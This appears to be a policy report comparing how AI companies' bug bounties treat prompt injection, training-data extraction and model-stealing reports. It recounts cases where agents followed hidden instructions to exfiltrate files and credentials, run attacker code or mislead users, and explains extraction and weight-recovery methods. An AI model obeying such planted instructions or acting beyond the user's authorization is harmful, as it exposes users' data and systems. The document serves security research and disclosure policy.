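Anthropic did not fix the flaw quickly after putting the finding in scope. In January 2026, it released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work with files on the user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that the same upload route still worked. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* states that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger reported but had not fixed it.

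In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property records, along with a document from the internet that contained hidden instructions. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers to the attacker's account. It never asked for approval, so relying on permission requests would not have helped the user catch the attack.

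The main demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also made the more capable Opus 4.5 leak customer records in a separate test. A better model may resist more hidden instructions, but this result is a good reason to also check where uploads are sent.

Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it is unfair to expect this of people who aren't programmers. He seems right, especially because a user would have had to open the details of a running command to see where the file was going. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic later confirmed plans to change Cowork's isolated environment and how it interacts with the upload interface. Both are changes to infrastructure,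 the subject of the bounty that Anthropic opened in May.

Anthropic has also paid for at least one report of data theft by prompt injection. The researcher Aonan Guan found that hidden instructions could make Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes to software, reveal credentials. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the reward was $100 and that Anthropic published neither an advisory nor a CVE number. The May bounty rules offer the same amount for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation. Such a payment rewards a useful finding without committing the company to change the product.

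The bounty also treats products in research preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month. PromptArmor's report on Cowork would have fallen within that period, even though Cowork users were already connecting real files.

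## Reports declined as known limitations or the user's responsibility

Anthropic miscategorized Rehberger's report and then corrected itself. In other disputes, the company declines a report even though the researcher has demonstrated a real effect. It may say that it already knows about the weakness, that it is working on a general fix, that the user accepted the risk, or that the attack crossed no boundary. Companies often conflate these reasons, but they are separate claims, and a researcher needs different evidence to answer each.

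| Reason for declining | What the company is claiming | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| It already knows about the weakness | The report contains nothing new | A route or an effect the company had not recorded |
| A broad mitigation is under way | One repair will stop this attack and others like it | An attack that still works after the repair |
| The user configured or approved it | The user agreed to what happened | Evidence that the user agreed to something narrower |
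| The attack crossed no boundary | Nobody gained access they lacked before | Harm to another person's data or permissions |

### Google's known issues for Antigravity

On November 18, 2025, Google released Antigravity, a coding program whose AI agent edits files, runs commands and browses the web. Researchers began reporting flaws the same day, and Google then published a page of known issues, according to Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. A known limitation is a weakness the vendor already acknowledges and will not reward as a new finding.

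The page had two entries. Google acknowledged that outside text could lead the agent to leak files from the user's computer, and could make it run commands if the user had let it run them without always asking. Google said it was working on fixes, and invited reports of attacks that ran commands with automatic execution switched off.

The security company Mindgard reported a different effect on November 19. Its *Forced Descent* (2025) describes how a malicious project could plant a command that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user removed and reinstalled the program. Mindgard's test command only wrote a harmless file, but an attacker's could have done anything the user's account allowed. The attack worked in the strictest settings, including with automatic execution off.

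Two days later, Google closed the report as intended behavior and told Mindgard "we already know about this issue". These are different reasons, since a company may be about to repair a flaw it knows about but has nothing to repair if the product is behaving as intended.

Mindgard replied that neither entry covered its finding, and Google reopened the report that day. On November 25, Google widened the entry on leaks to include "multiple vectors" without telling Mindgard, which still did not think the entry covered its finding. Mindgard then published its findings. Google responded that the product team would decide whether to fix the flaw, and that the flaw didn't seem severe enough for a reward, though a panel would look at it again. Mindgard had reported no fix by December 8, when it last updated its account.

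Google had a better argument than its replies suggest. The underlying weakness is much like the one Google had listed, because a stranger can write a project's rules file and the developer who opens the project may never read it. This holds even though Mindgard denies that the attack was prompt injection, on the grounds that Google designed Antigravity to obey that file. The developer also had to mark the project as trusted, but this is weak evidence of trust because Mindgard found that the agent doesn't work at all in an untrusted project. But the effect went well beyond the list, since a warning that Antigravity might leak files wouldn't lead users to expect a backdoor that survives reinstallation.

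Other researchers got similar answers. Google told Adam Swanda that an indirect prompt injection in Antigravity was expected behavior or a known issue, and out of scope, according to the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025).

### What another report is worth

The best argument for refusing to pay is that a bounty is meant to buy information the company lacks. Once Google knows that outside text can steer Antigravity's agent, its engineers learn nothing new from another demonstration. Microsoft points out that the risk exists whenever an attacker controls part of what a model reads, so the variants are endless, as they are with jailbreaks. Paying for each one would leave staff less time to work on a fix that might stop them all.

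Unlike the fixability argument, OpenAI's 2023 reason for excluding jailbreaks, this argument also applies to flaws that a company can repair completely. Bounties ordinarily refuse duplicates for the same reason, and Google's 2023 criteria for AI already excluded issues the company knew about. Publishing a list of known issues is better than keeping one internally, because researchers can check it before they start work and users get a warning.

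The argument is sound when a new report shows a listed route leading to a listed harm, but much weaker when a report about a known weakness also reveals a new fault. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, hidden text in an online guide led the agent to send a user's credentials and code to an attacker. A default setting meant to block access to the credentials file did not stop the agent from opening it another way. The default list of approved websites also included one where anyone can collect incoming data. Programmers could fix both faults without solving prompt injection.

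PromptArmor published its findings without first reporting them to Google, because Google had indicated that it already knew about such risks. PromptArmor may have given up a valid claim, because its main attack used Antigravity's browser agent, which Google left out of both entries in the text that Mindgard quotes. But *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes the same page as covering attacks through the browser agent. If specialists can't agree on what a list covers, the list will probably discourage some reports that the company needs.

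Users remain at risk from a known flaw until the company acts on it. In May 2025, Rehberger reported leaks in Windsurf, a coding tool whose code Google later licensed, to its makers. Six months later, the same leaks were in Antigravity. Embrace The Red describes the fixes as relatively simple, such as asking the user before the agent uses a connected tool.

Google did pay a bounty for a later attack that defeated a specific protection. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found a prompt injection that ran an attacker's code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode. Pillar reported it on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28. Secure Mode exists to contain a misled agent, so already knowing that the agent could be misled did not excuse Secure Mode's failure. Mindgard's attack had also defeated a protection, a setting that should have kept the agent from writing outside the project,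 so it had a strong claim to the same treatment.

### Microsoft's exclusion for broad mitigations

Microsoft has a separate exclusion for flaws it hopes to fix as a group. Its Copilot bounty normally doesn't pay for vulnerability patterns or categories "for which Microsoft is actively investigating broad mitigations", and the Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty contained the same wording. Both programs list publicly known flaws as a different exclusion, since a company can know about a flaw without doing anything about it.

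A broad fix is often better than a series of small ones. If twenty researchers each find a different kind of link through which Copilot can leak data, Microsoft could block each kind separately, or it could stop Copilot from loading any link supplied by an outsider, which would also cover kinds that nobody has reported yet. Microsoft would gain little by paying for each report while its engineers build the broad fix.

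But "investigating" a pattern is a much weaker commitment than repairing it. Microsoft doesn't name the affected patterns in the bounty's rules or limit how long an investigation can last, so researchers can't tell in advance whether a finding qualifies. Anthropic has a similar rule for bypasses of Claude Code's permission requests, but it at least names the type of flaw it is repairing.

A broad repair can also take a long time or fail to fix the flaw. *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that made Microsoft 365 Copilot quietly alter a report. Copilot also copied the instructions into the finished file, so that file could affect the next document. Microsoft released two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

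There is no indication that Microsoft used its exclusion to reject this report, but the case shows how the exclusion could work against the company's interests. A researcher who got past one of those fixes would give Microsoft valuable evidence that the fix had failed. Yet the exclusion could cover that finding if Microsoft were still investigating a broader mitigation. A better rule would suspend rewards for a pattern for a stated period, then pay for attacks that work after the fix.

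Microsoft reviews submissions case by case, and a report outside the Copilot bounty's scope may still earn a reward under its standard policy.

### A calendar event that ran code

In February 2026 the dispute over user responsibility moved to the extensions for Claude's desktop app, which let the model use other software on the computer. These extensions run with the user's full privileges and no sandbox. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who had connected Claude to Google Calendar and installed an extension that could run commands. The user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run code, and Claude followed them.

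LayerX, a browser security company, says the flaw affected 50 extensions with more than 10,000 active users. It rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks a company designs its product to withstand.

Anthropic declined to fix the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions because users choose which extensions to run and what permissions to give them. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine (*New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*) that the attack works only if the victim has intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic advised users to be as careful with these extensions as with any third-party software.

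This answers part of LayerX's complaint. LayerX stressed that the attack needed no confirmation, but according to Anthropic, that was because the user had already given permission. LayerX's figure of 10,000 counts users of the extensions, without showing how many had set them up this way. People who let a program run commands without asking have accepted some risk, and Anthropic can't guarantee the safety of every combination of tools they choose. Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Code users who turn on automatic edits.

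The comparison with third-party software is less convincing. A user who carefully inspected the extension would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful instructions came from a calendar event. As with Gemini and a user's windows, permission to run commands did not cover commands that a stranger put in a calendar event. The request to "take care of it" was vague, but a user could reasonably expect Claude to reschedule a meeting rather than install software.

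Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, replied that AI tools need deep access to be useful, but that their vendors don't consider themselves responsible when attackers exploit that access. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that states who must secure each layer. Anthropic could do its share by, for example, requiring approval whenever outside text leads to a command, though users who had turned off approval prompts might find this annoying.

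### GitHub's version of shared responsibility

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, published its own account of shared responsibility in May 2026. It says it invests heavily in detecting malicious content, but that users must decide which content to trust. If a user gives an AI tool a document containing a prompt injection, GitHub generally considers this the user's responsibility because "the user decided to trust that content".

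That is reasonable for someone who downloads and runs a stranger's program, but it poorly describes someone who asks an AI tool to examine a stranger's code, which is another of GitHub's examples. People often ask for this before they have decided whether to trust the code.

The bounty's rules draw a more useful line. GitHub won't pay a researcher just for showing that outside text can influence its Copilot coding assistant. It may pay if the text leads to one of these effects:

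- someone gains privileges or bypasses an authorization rule;
- data leaks from another customer or another repository (a stored software project);
- Copilot takes an unauthorized action without a required confirmation, or bypasses an enforced safety control.

The difference matters for a flaw like RoguePilot, which Orca Security discovered. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue, a page for discussing a bug or request, could let an attacker use Copilot to take control of a repository. The takeover looks like a clear bypass of authorization under the bounty's rules, because reading an issue doesn't give its author permission to control the project, even if the victim chose to trust the issue. Microsoft patched the flaw after Orca reported it.

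GitHub restructured its bounty program in July 2026 but did not change how it treats prompt injection. For reports made from July 27, GitHub (2026) introduced fixed payments for each severity level, better rewards for invited researchers, and a limit on submissions from people without a track record. The current prompt injection rule is word for word the same as the one in *Ineligible submissions*, a GitHub list that predates the restructuring.

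GitHub's current rules contain exclusions that the earlier list lacked. If Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it, GitHub attributes the result to the user's decision. A report qualifies only if the change took effect without the confirmation it normally needs. GitHub also expects outside text to influence its coding agent within the repository where the agent is working. A researcher has to show that the agent reached something outside that repository, or that its changes bypassed a required review.

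These exclusions make clear what researchers need to prove, unlike Microsoft's rule on broad mitigations. Reports are still hard to judge when hidden instructions make Copilot describe a harmful change as harmless, and Gemini's confirmations raise the same difficulty.

### Hidden characters in Gemini

Google relied on the user's judgment in a case where the user couldn't see the attack. FireTail, a security company, tested assistants with characters that computers can read but screens don't display. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation that looks normal to the recipient but contains hidden text that makes Gemini give the user false details about the event. Cyber Security News reported another example, in which hidden text in a product review makes the assistant's summary promote a scam website.

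FireTail reported the problem to Google on September 18, 2025, and published it after Google declined to act. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Social engineering means tricking a person instead of breaking into a system. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google left responsibility with the user.

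Google had some grounds for this. A false summary doesn't move anyone's data, and the user still has to believe it or visit the website. Microsoft would probably call it a content issue. Removing the hidden characters also wouldn't stop an attacker from using visible text or text too small to read.

However, people can resist social engineering only if they have something to judge, such as the sender and wording of a suspicious email. A Gemini user sees an ordinary invitation and a confident answer from their own assistant, with no sign that the two differ. A partial defense was also available. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not.

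Google's claim that the attack could only lead to social engineering soon proved wrong. In November 2025, Rehberger used the same kind of characters to hide instructions in a source code file, and Antigravity, running on Gemini 3, followed them and ran commands. Embrace The Red notes that Google had not addressed the weakness in the model or its API, so products built on Gemini inherited it. Rehberger had first reported it when Gemini was still called Bard. A weakness that only misleads a user in a chat window can compromise a computer once the same model controls an agent, which is a good reason to reconsider declined reports before releasing a new product.

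### Copilot findings that crossed no boundary

In January 2026 the engineer John Russell publicized four findings about Copilot that Microsoft had declined. According to TecnetOne, he had used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt, disguised files to get past an upload restriction, and run commands in the isolated environment where Copilot executes code. Microsoft answered that these findings affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorized access to data or greater privileges.

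Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. This is good evidence against some commentators' claim that the behavior is an unavoidable limitation of language models. It does not answer Microsoft's argument that no security boundary had failed, because one company may choose to block something that another safely allows.

On the evidence Russell presented, Microsoft's decision seems right. Running commands in an isolated environment is harmless to others unless the commands can escape it. Getting a forbidden file past the upload filter shows that the filter is unreliable, but a researcher would still need to show what the file could do. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, similarly doesn't regard exposing a system prompt as a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or if the developer relies on it to enforce security.

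Microsoft did fix a different Copilot attack that month, called Reprompt. According to HackingPassion, the fix came about a week after Russell's disclosure. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft confirmed the patch. If a victim clicked one link, the attacker could steal their conversation history, location and details of recently used files, and the theft continued after the victim closed Copilot. Reprompt passed the victim test because an outsider obtained someone else's data.

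Nothing suggests that Reprompt used any of Russell's findings. But attackers often combine weaknesses, and a weakness that crosses no boundary on its own may help with an attack that does. An unreliable upload filter, for example, would matter much more if someone later found a way to make Copilot share the uploaded file with other users. Microsoft can reasonably refuse to pay until a researcher demonstrates that second step, as long as it keeps the first report and reviews it again when Copilot gains new abilities.

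## Extraction of training data and Meta's privacy rule

In the leaks described so far, an attacker took private data from a mailbox, a folder or a conversation. A language model can also reveal text that it learned during training, and a person can get this text by asking the model for it, without tricking another user. Meta has named this kind of leak in its bounty rules since 2024. Google and Microsoft have also accepted reports of it, but their decisions depend on how private the text was.

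### How a model memorizes text

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. This mostly teaches the model general patterns of language, but sometimes the model learns a passage so well that it can reproduce it word for word. The model has then memorized the passage, and someone who gets the model to output it has extracted training data.

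Models are more likely to reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, but they can also reproduce text that appears in only one document. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

### How to show that text was not invented

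An output that looks private may be fabricated, because models can produce plausible names, addresses and phone numbers that belong to nobody. To prove extraction, researchers look for the output in text that the model probably learned from. The match has to be long enough to rule out coincidence. Many people have independently written "thank you for your time and consideration", so a model that produces the phrase has not revealed anyone's letter.

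Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, required a verbatim match of at least 50 tokens, or a little under 40 English words. To choose this threshold, they compared large public training datasets with news articles written after the datasets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that length to be safe. They also ignored repetitive output, such as long runs of blank space.

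Later work supports a long threshold. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. They gave it the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from newer entries, then checked whether it continued them exactly.

| Length of continuation | Correct on passages from training | Correct on newer passages |
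|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | About 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | Close to zero |

The model could not have memorized the newer passages, so its correct answers on them came from ordinary prediction. At 10 tokens, ordinary prediction could account for about 24% of the apparent memorization (1.84 ÷ 7.54). At 50 tokens, the model completed only one newer passage, but that passage contained text it had seen in training.

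The same comparison leads to a more general test. A researcher scores the suspect passage by the probability the model assigns to it, then scores *N* similar passages the model can't have seen. If *k* of these score at least as high as the suspect passage, the p-value is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1). With 5,000 unseen passages and none scoring as high, the p-value is 1 in 5,001, which means an unseen passage would stand out this clearly by chance at most about 0.02% of the time.

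In a bounty report, a researcher could easily mistake text the model repeated from the prompt for extracted training data. The test also exposes this mistake, because the model will repeat text it wasn't trained on just as well, and the suspect passage won't stand out. Outsiders often can't see the probabilities a commercial model assigns, but the company's staff can run the test for them.

### The 2023 attack on ChatGPT

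OpenAI kept ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues combined four large public datasets into a nine-terabyte collection of text that probably overlapped with it. When they used ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to a 50-token match with this collection. They then found an unusual kind of prompt that made ChatGPT stop acting like an assistant and produce text like that in its training data. Training text appeared about 150 times as often with this kind of prompt as with ordinary ones.

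The researchers recovered more than 10,000 unique passages for $200 in usage fees, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included parts of novels, complete poems, computer code and a person's email signature with contact details. The researchers also searched 15,000 outputs for personal information and checked what they found against their collection. They report that 16.9% of the tested outputs contained memorized personal information. This percentage applies to outputs produced by the attack, not to ordinary chats or to people. They put the number of people affected in the dozens.

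Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained details that matched the collection. ChatGPT may have invented the details in the rest, or learned them from pages that the collection lacked. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers found matches for 150 of 494 sampled outputs when they searched the web by hand, but for only 70 when they checked the collection.

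The study also found that a standard test for memorization would have missed most of the text ChatGPT had memorized. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 long passages they knew it had memorized, it completed only 3.5% of the passages. A related OpenAI model that was not built for conversation completed 75%. ChatGPT's training as an assistant had apparently hidden the memorized text without removing it.

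The researchers discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, and reported it to OpenAI on August 30. They gave the company 90 days to address it before publishing the paper in November. Their disclosure statement does not mention a reply from OpenAI. By early August, several other people had noticed the same odd behavior without realizing that some of the output was real training text. A bounty reviewer could have made the same mistake and dismissed a report as a hallucination.

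OpenAI's 2023 rules made an exception for outputs with a verifiable security impact, and it is unclear whether such a report would have met it. OpenAI could have verified the leak by searching its training data, but its staff would still have had to decide whether revealing a passage already on the public web had any security impact.

### Extraction from later models

Later models with stronger safeguards have also reproduced long passages from their training data, although Nasr and colleagues believed their attack worked only on the version of ChatGPT they studied. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover copyrighted novels from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more.

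The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered nearly word for word in a single run with each model.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The runs used different settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking of the models. The book was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. All four companies have since released newer models, which may leak more or less than these did.

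Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies on September 9, 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disappeared from Claude's chat interface by late November, but this may have been a routine retirement.

Findings like these would probably not earn a bounty, even though they prove extraction more convincingly than most reports could. Anyone can buy the novel, so extracting its text reveals no secret. The possible victim is the copyright holder, and Google's 2023 criteria excluded copyright issues, which had a separate reporting channel. Where the researchers needed a jailbreak, a reviewer would have another reason to reject the report.

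A model can also memorize text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the book verbatim. If the model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of producing a passage on each attempt, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues propose using the term "extractable memorization" only when someone could obtain the text within a realistic number of queries. A bounty program could sensibly adopt the same condition, since it pays for what an attacker can actually get.

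### How Meta brought AI into its bounty

In September 2023, Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* announced that security researchers could test the company's new AI features through its existing bug bounty. The announcement gave no special definition of an AI vulnerability. Meta gave one in 2024, when it invited reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its large language models. Its example was extracting training data, including by model inversion, which means working backward from a model's outputs to the data it learned from.

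Meta does not define "integral". It probably means that the problem must lie in the model itself and not in the website around it, which Meta's ordinary rules already covered. The clause doesn't require the training data to be secret, personal or sensitive. On a literal reading, extracting a page of an old encyclopedia would qualify. But Meta bases rewards on risk, impact and the number of vulnerable users, and warns that extremely low-risk issues may earn nothing.

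This clause fits the rest of Meta's program. Meta's general definition of a security bug includes anything in its services that creates a privacy risk, and the company has long paid for reports about exposed personal data, even when the data is already easy to find. In *Expanding Our Bug Bounty Program to Address Scraping* (2021), Meta offered rewards for finding openly accessible databases with personal or sensitive data from at least 100,000 Facebook users. Meta (2025) later listed a University of Vienna study among the year's best finds. The researchers had checked a huge number of possible phone numbers to see which belonged to WhatsApp users, and collected only public information about those users. Meta treated this as a problem because the researchers could collect far more than Meta intended.

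Meta also accepts reports of leaked training data, which the fixability argument would exclude. Programmers can block a prompt that triggers a leak, but the memorized text stays in the model. Nasr and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents before training only slightly reduced the total amount they could extract from one family of models. If a second researcher shows that a reported flaw remains or is worse than Meta thought, Meta may pay for that report too. This rule is useful for memorization because a repair can easily block one prompt and miss another.

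Meta's clause on language models does not mention jailbreaks or false answers, but a report about either would have to show a privacy or security issue. Meta's general exclusions include spam, social engineering and denial of service. The company asks people to send feedback outside the bounty's scope through other channels. People can report a bad answer with the feedback tool built into Meta's AI features. In 2023 Meta said it would use this feedback to train its models and to detect violations of its policies automatically.

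The rule seems to have changed little since 2024. Meta's current scope page uses almost the same words about language models as its 2024 guidance, and Meta appears not to have revised them in 2026. In early 2025, Meta said it had received several impactful reports about its generative AI tools but did not describe them. In its review that November, Meta did not mention training data, but it announced that it was expanding a pilot that invites research teams to study abuse as well as conventional vulnerabilities.

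### The difficulty of collecting evidence

Meta's rules on responsible research make its clause on training data harder to use. Under Meta's *Terms & conditions*, a researcher who accidentally reaches another person's data must stop any activity that might reveal more, tell Meta exactly what they saw, and delete the data. A researcher who continues may lose the program's legal protection.

This rule makes sense for a flaw in a website, where one exposed record is usually enough to prove the flaw exists. It suits memorization less well, because a single phone number could be a lucky guess, and the natural way to rule that out is to look for more. Nasr and colleagues gathered thousands of passages before they could estimate how often ChatGPT leaked personal information. A researcher who did the same to one of Meta's models could breach the terms after the first few outputs. Meta could solve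 this by asking its own staff to run the larger test once a researcher has supplied one credible example.

Anthropic's bounty has similar rules against collecting or keeping other people's data, but it does not mention training data. Its exclusion for a model's content and responses might therefore cover a memorized record that Claude revealed. Anthropic accepted Rehberger's report, which suggests that it would make an exception for a leak of another user's data, but that case did not involve memorization.

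Anthropic was more explicit in an earlier program, which invited selected researchers to test a new safety system in August 2024. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that the company would not accept a flaw that made a model output credit card information once but could not be reproduced. This limit was reasonable because the program was looking for jailbreaks that worked consistently across many kinds of harmful request. It would be a poor rule for privacy, because a thief can use a real card number that leaks only once.

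### What Google and Microsoft count as private

In 2023, Google accepted reports of training data extraction only if they revealed "sensitive, non-public information". Google described the attack as "also called membership inference", but researchers and Microsoft use that term for a narrower attack, in which someone who already has a record finds out only whether the model was trained on it. That can still be a serious breach of privacy. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

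Google's current AI program has no separate category for training data. Leaking someone's private records would probably count as sensitive data exfiltration, but extracting public text would not clearly fit any category.

Microsoft has the most detailed rules. It distinguishes several attacks that use a model's normal interface to learn about its data, and rates each by how confidential the data is.

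| Attack | What the attacker learns | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference | A sensitive detail missing from a record the attacker partly knows | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | The contents of individual training records | Important | Moderate | Low |
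| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed into the model | Important | Low | Low |

These ratings apply only if the attacker can be confident enough of the result or recover the data accurately enough. For reconstruction, Microsoft's example is a copy that the attacker could not have made without access to the model. Copying a public web page seems to fail that condition, yet Microsoft still lists a Low rating for public data. The Low rating may have little practical effect, because the Copilot bounty extended its rewards in 2025 to Moderate flaws but not to Low ones.

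Microsoft avoids Google's sharp division between public and non-public data, but some of its severity ratings are odd. It rates recovering general data as Moderate if the data came from training and Low if another user typed it. It rates stealing a confidential conversation through input extraction as only Important, even if the victim does nothing, but a prompt injection that did the same would be Critical. Microsoft may assume that input extraction gives an attacker less choice of victim, but it doesn't explain the difference.

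### One phone number from three sources

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot about a private person, and it answers with a phone number. Whether the companies would treat the answer as a vulnerability depends on where the number came from. The verdicts below follow from the companies' published rules and are not decisions the companies have made. The first two verdicts for Google use its 2023 criteria.

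| Origin of the number | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | Out of scope as a false answer | Not a vulnerability | Probably out of scope |
| The model memorized it from a public web page | Out of scope | Low | Fits the clause on training data, but may earn nothing |
| It came from another user's conversation | In scope if sensitive | Important if confidential, otherwise usually lower | In scope |

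If the model invented the phone number, it has not leaked anything. The number may still belong to a stranger, who could receive unwanted calls, but that harm comes from a false statement. Even Microsoft's category for misleading content may not apply, because it describes false information created with the intent to deceive.

A number memorized from a public page is harder to judge. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so it can't meet the 50-token threshold by itself. But digits are much less predictable than ordinary words. Even if the area code is known, there are ten million possible seven-digit endings, so a correct answer is unlikely to be a guess. Surrounding text, such as the rest of an email signature, would strengthen the evidence. The researcher would also have to make sure the chatbot hadn't looked up the number on the web.

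The best proof of memorization may also disqualify the report. If the signature appears on a web page, the model probably didn't invent it, but the number was public, which puts the report out of scope under Google's 2023 criteria. If the number came from a private document, the case for a reward is much stronger, but an outsider has no copy to compare it with, and only the company can search its training data. A fair program would therefore accept a credible example and do the search itself rather than close the report for lack of proof.

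A phone number may count as "public" because the person posted it on a forum years ago and has since deleted it, or because someone else posted it without permission. A company can reasonably give a leak of such a number lower priority than a leak from a private file. But Meta's treatment of scraped data is a better model than excluding these leaks completely, because a chatbot that reliably supplies phone numbers for thousands of named people does more harm than one old forum post.

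If the number came from another user's conversation, the companies' rules largely agree. In December 2024, a researcher found that Meta AI's servers would return other users' prompts and generated images to anyone who changed an identifying number in a request. The leak was easy to classify because the servers had failed to check who owned the material and the language model wasn't involved. Sandeep (2025) reports in *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* that Meta paid $10,000, deployed a temporary fix within a month and confirmed a full one in April. TechRadar's *Bug that would expose user AI prompts and responses patched* identifies the researcher as Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure.

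OpenAI sends reports of access to data beyond a user's permissions to its security bounty, so it would probably treat a similar flaw the same way. Its rules don't mention training data, so it's unclear how they would apply if a model trained on users' conversations later repeated one of them to someone else. Microsoft's and Meta's rules cover this as a leak of training data, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to decide whether it was a breach of confidentiality or a problem with the model's response.

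A researcher can investigate such leaks without exposing a real person by entering an invented phone number in one test account and checking whether the model ever reveals it in a second. If the number is random and appears nowhere else, even a short match is strong evidence that data has passed from one user to another.

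## Attacks on the vendor: copying a model and exhausting its computing power

A language model's answers can reveal text from its training data and facts about the model itself. Someone who asks enough questions may be able to work out part of the model or train a cheaper imitation of it. Other attacks make a model do far more computing than a request needs. The main victim of both kinds of attack is usually a company.

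Bounty programs treat copying a model as more serious than exhausting its computing power. Most exclude attacks that make a service slow or unavailable, although the conventional definition of a vulnerability covers loss of availability.

### Three ways to copy a model

The most direct way to steal a model is to break into its owner's systems and copy the files that contain its weights. This doesn't depend on how language models work, since a badly configured storage account can expose model files just as it can payroll records. Microsoft assesses such leaks under its ordinary rules on information disclosure and reserves its AI rules for attacks that use the model itself.

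In model extraction, the attacker only queries the model and may need no more access than a paying customer. One method is to calculate some of the model's weights from its answers. Another is distillation, which means training a second model to imitate the first one's answers.

These methods produce different kinds of copy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes copies that perform as well as the original on some tasks from copies that respond like the original to every input. A distilled student can be very good at programming and still differ from its teacher in most other ways. Carlini and colleagues wanted the exact numbers inside the model and showed that OpenAI customers could calculate some of them.

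### How a model's scores reveal its size

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 for GPT-4) a score, called a logit. It computes all these scores from the hidden state, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far. To do this, it multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table of weights, its final layer. The length of the hidden state is the model's hidden dimension. Companies often keep this number secret because it roughly indicates the size of the whole model.

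The scores for a prompt *p* are *z* = *W* · *g*(*p*), where *g*(*p*) is the hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, and *W* is the final layer, which has one row of *h* weights for each token. The list of scores therefore contains only *h* independent numbers, however many tokens there are.

For example, suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its final layer gives the tokens the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the right-hand column of this table.

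| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 0 | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

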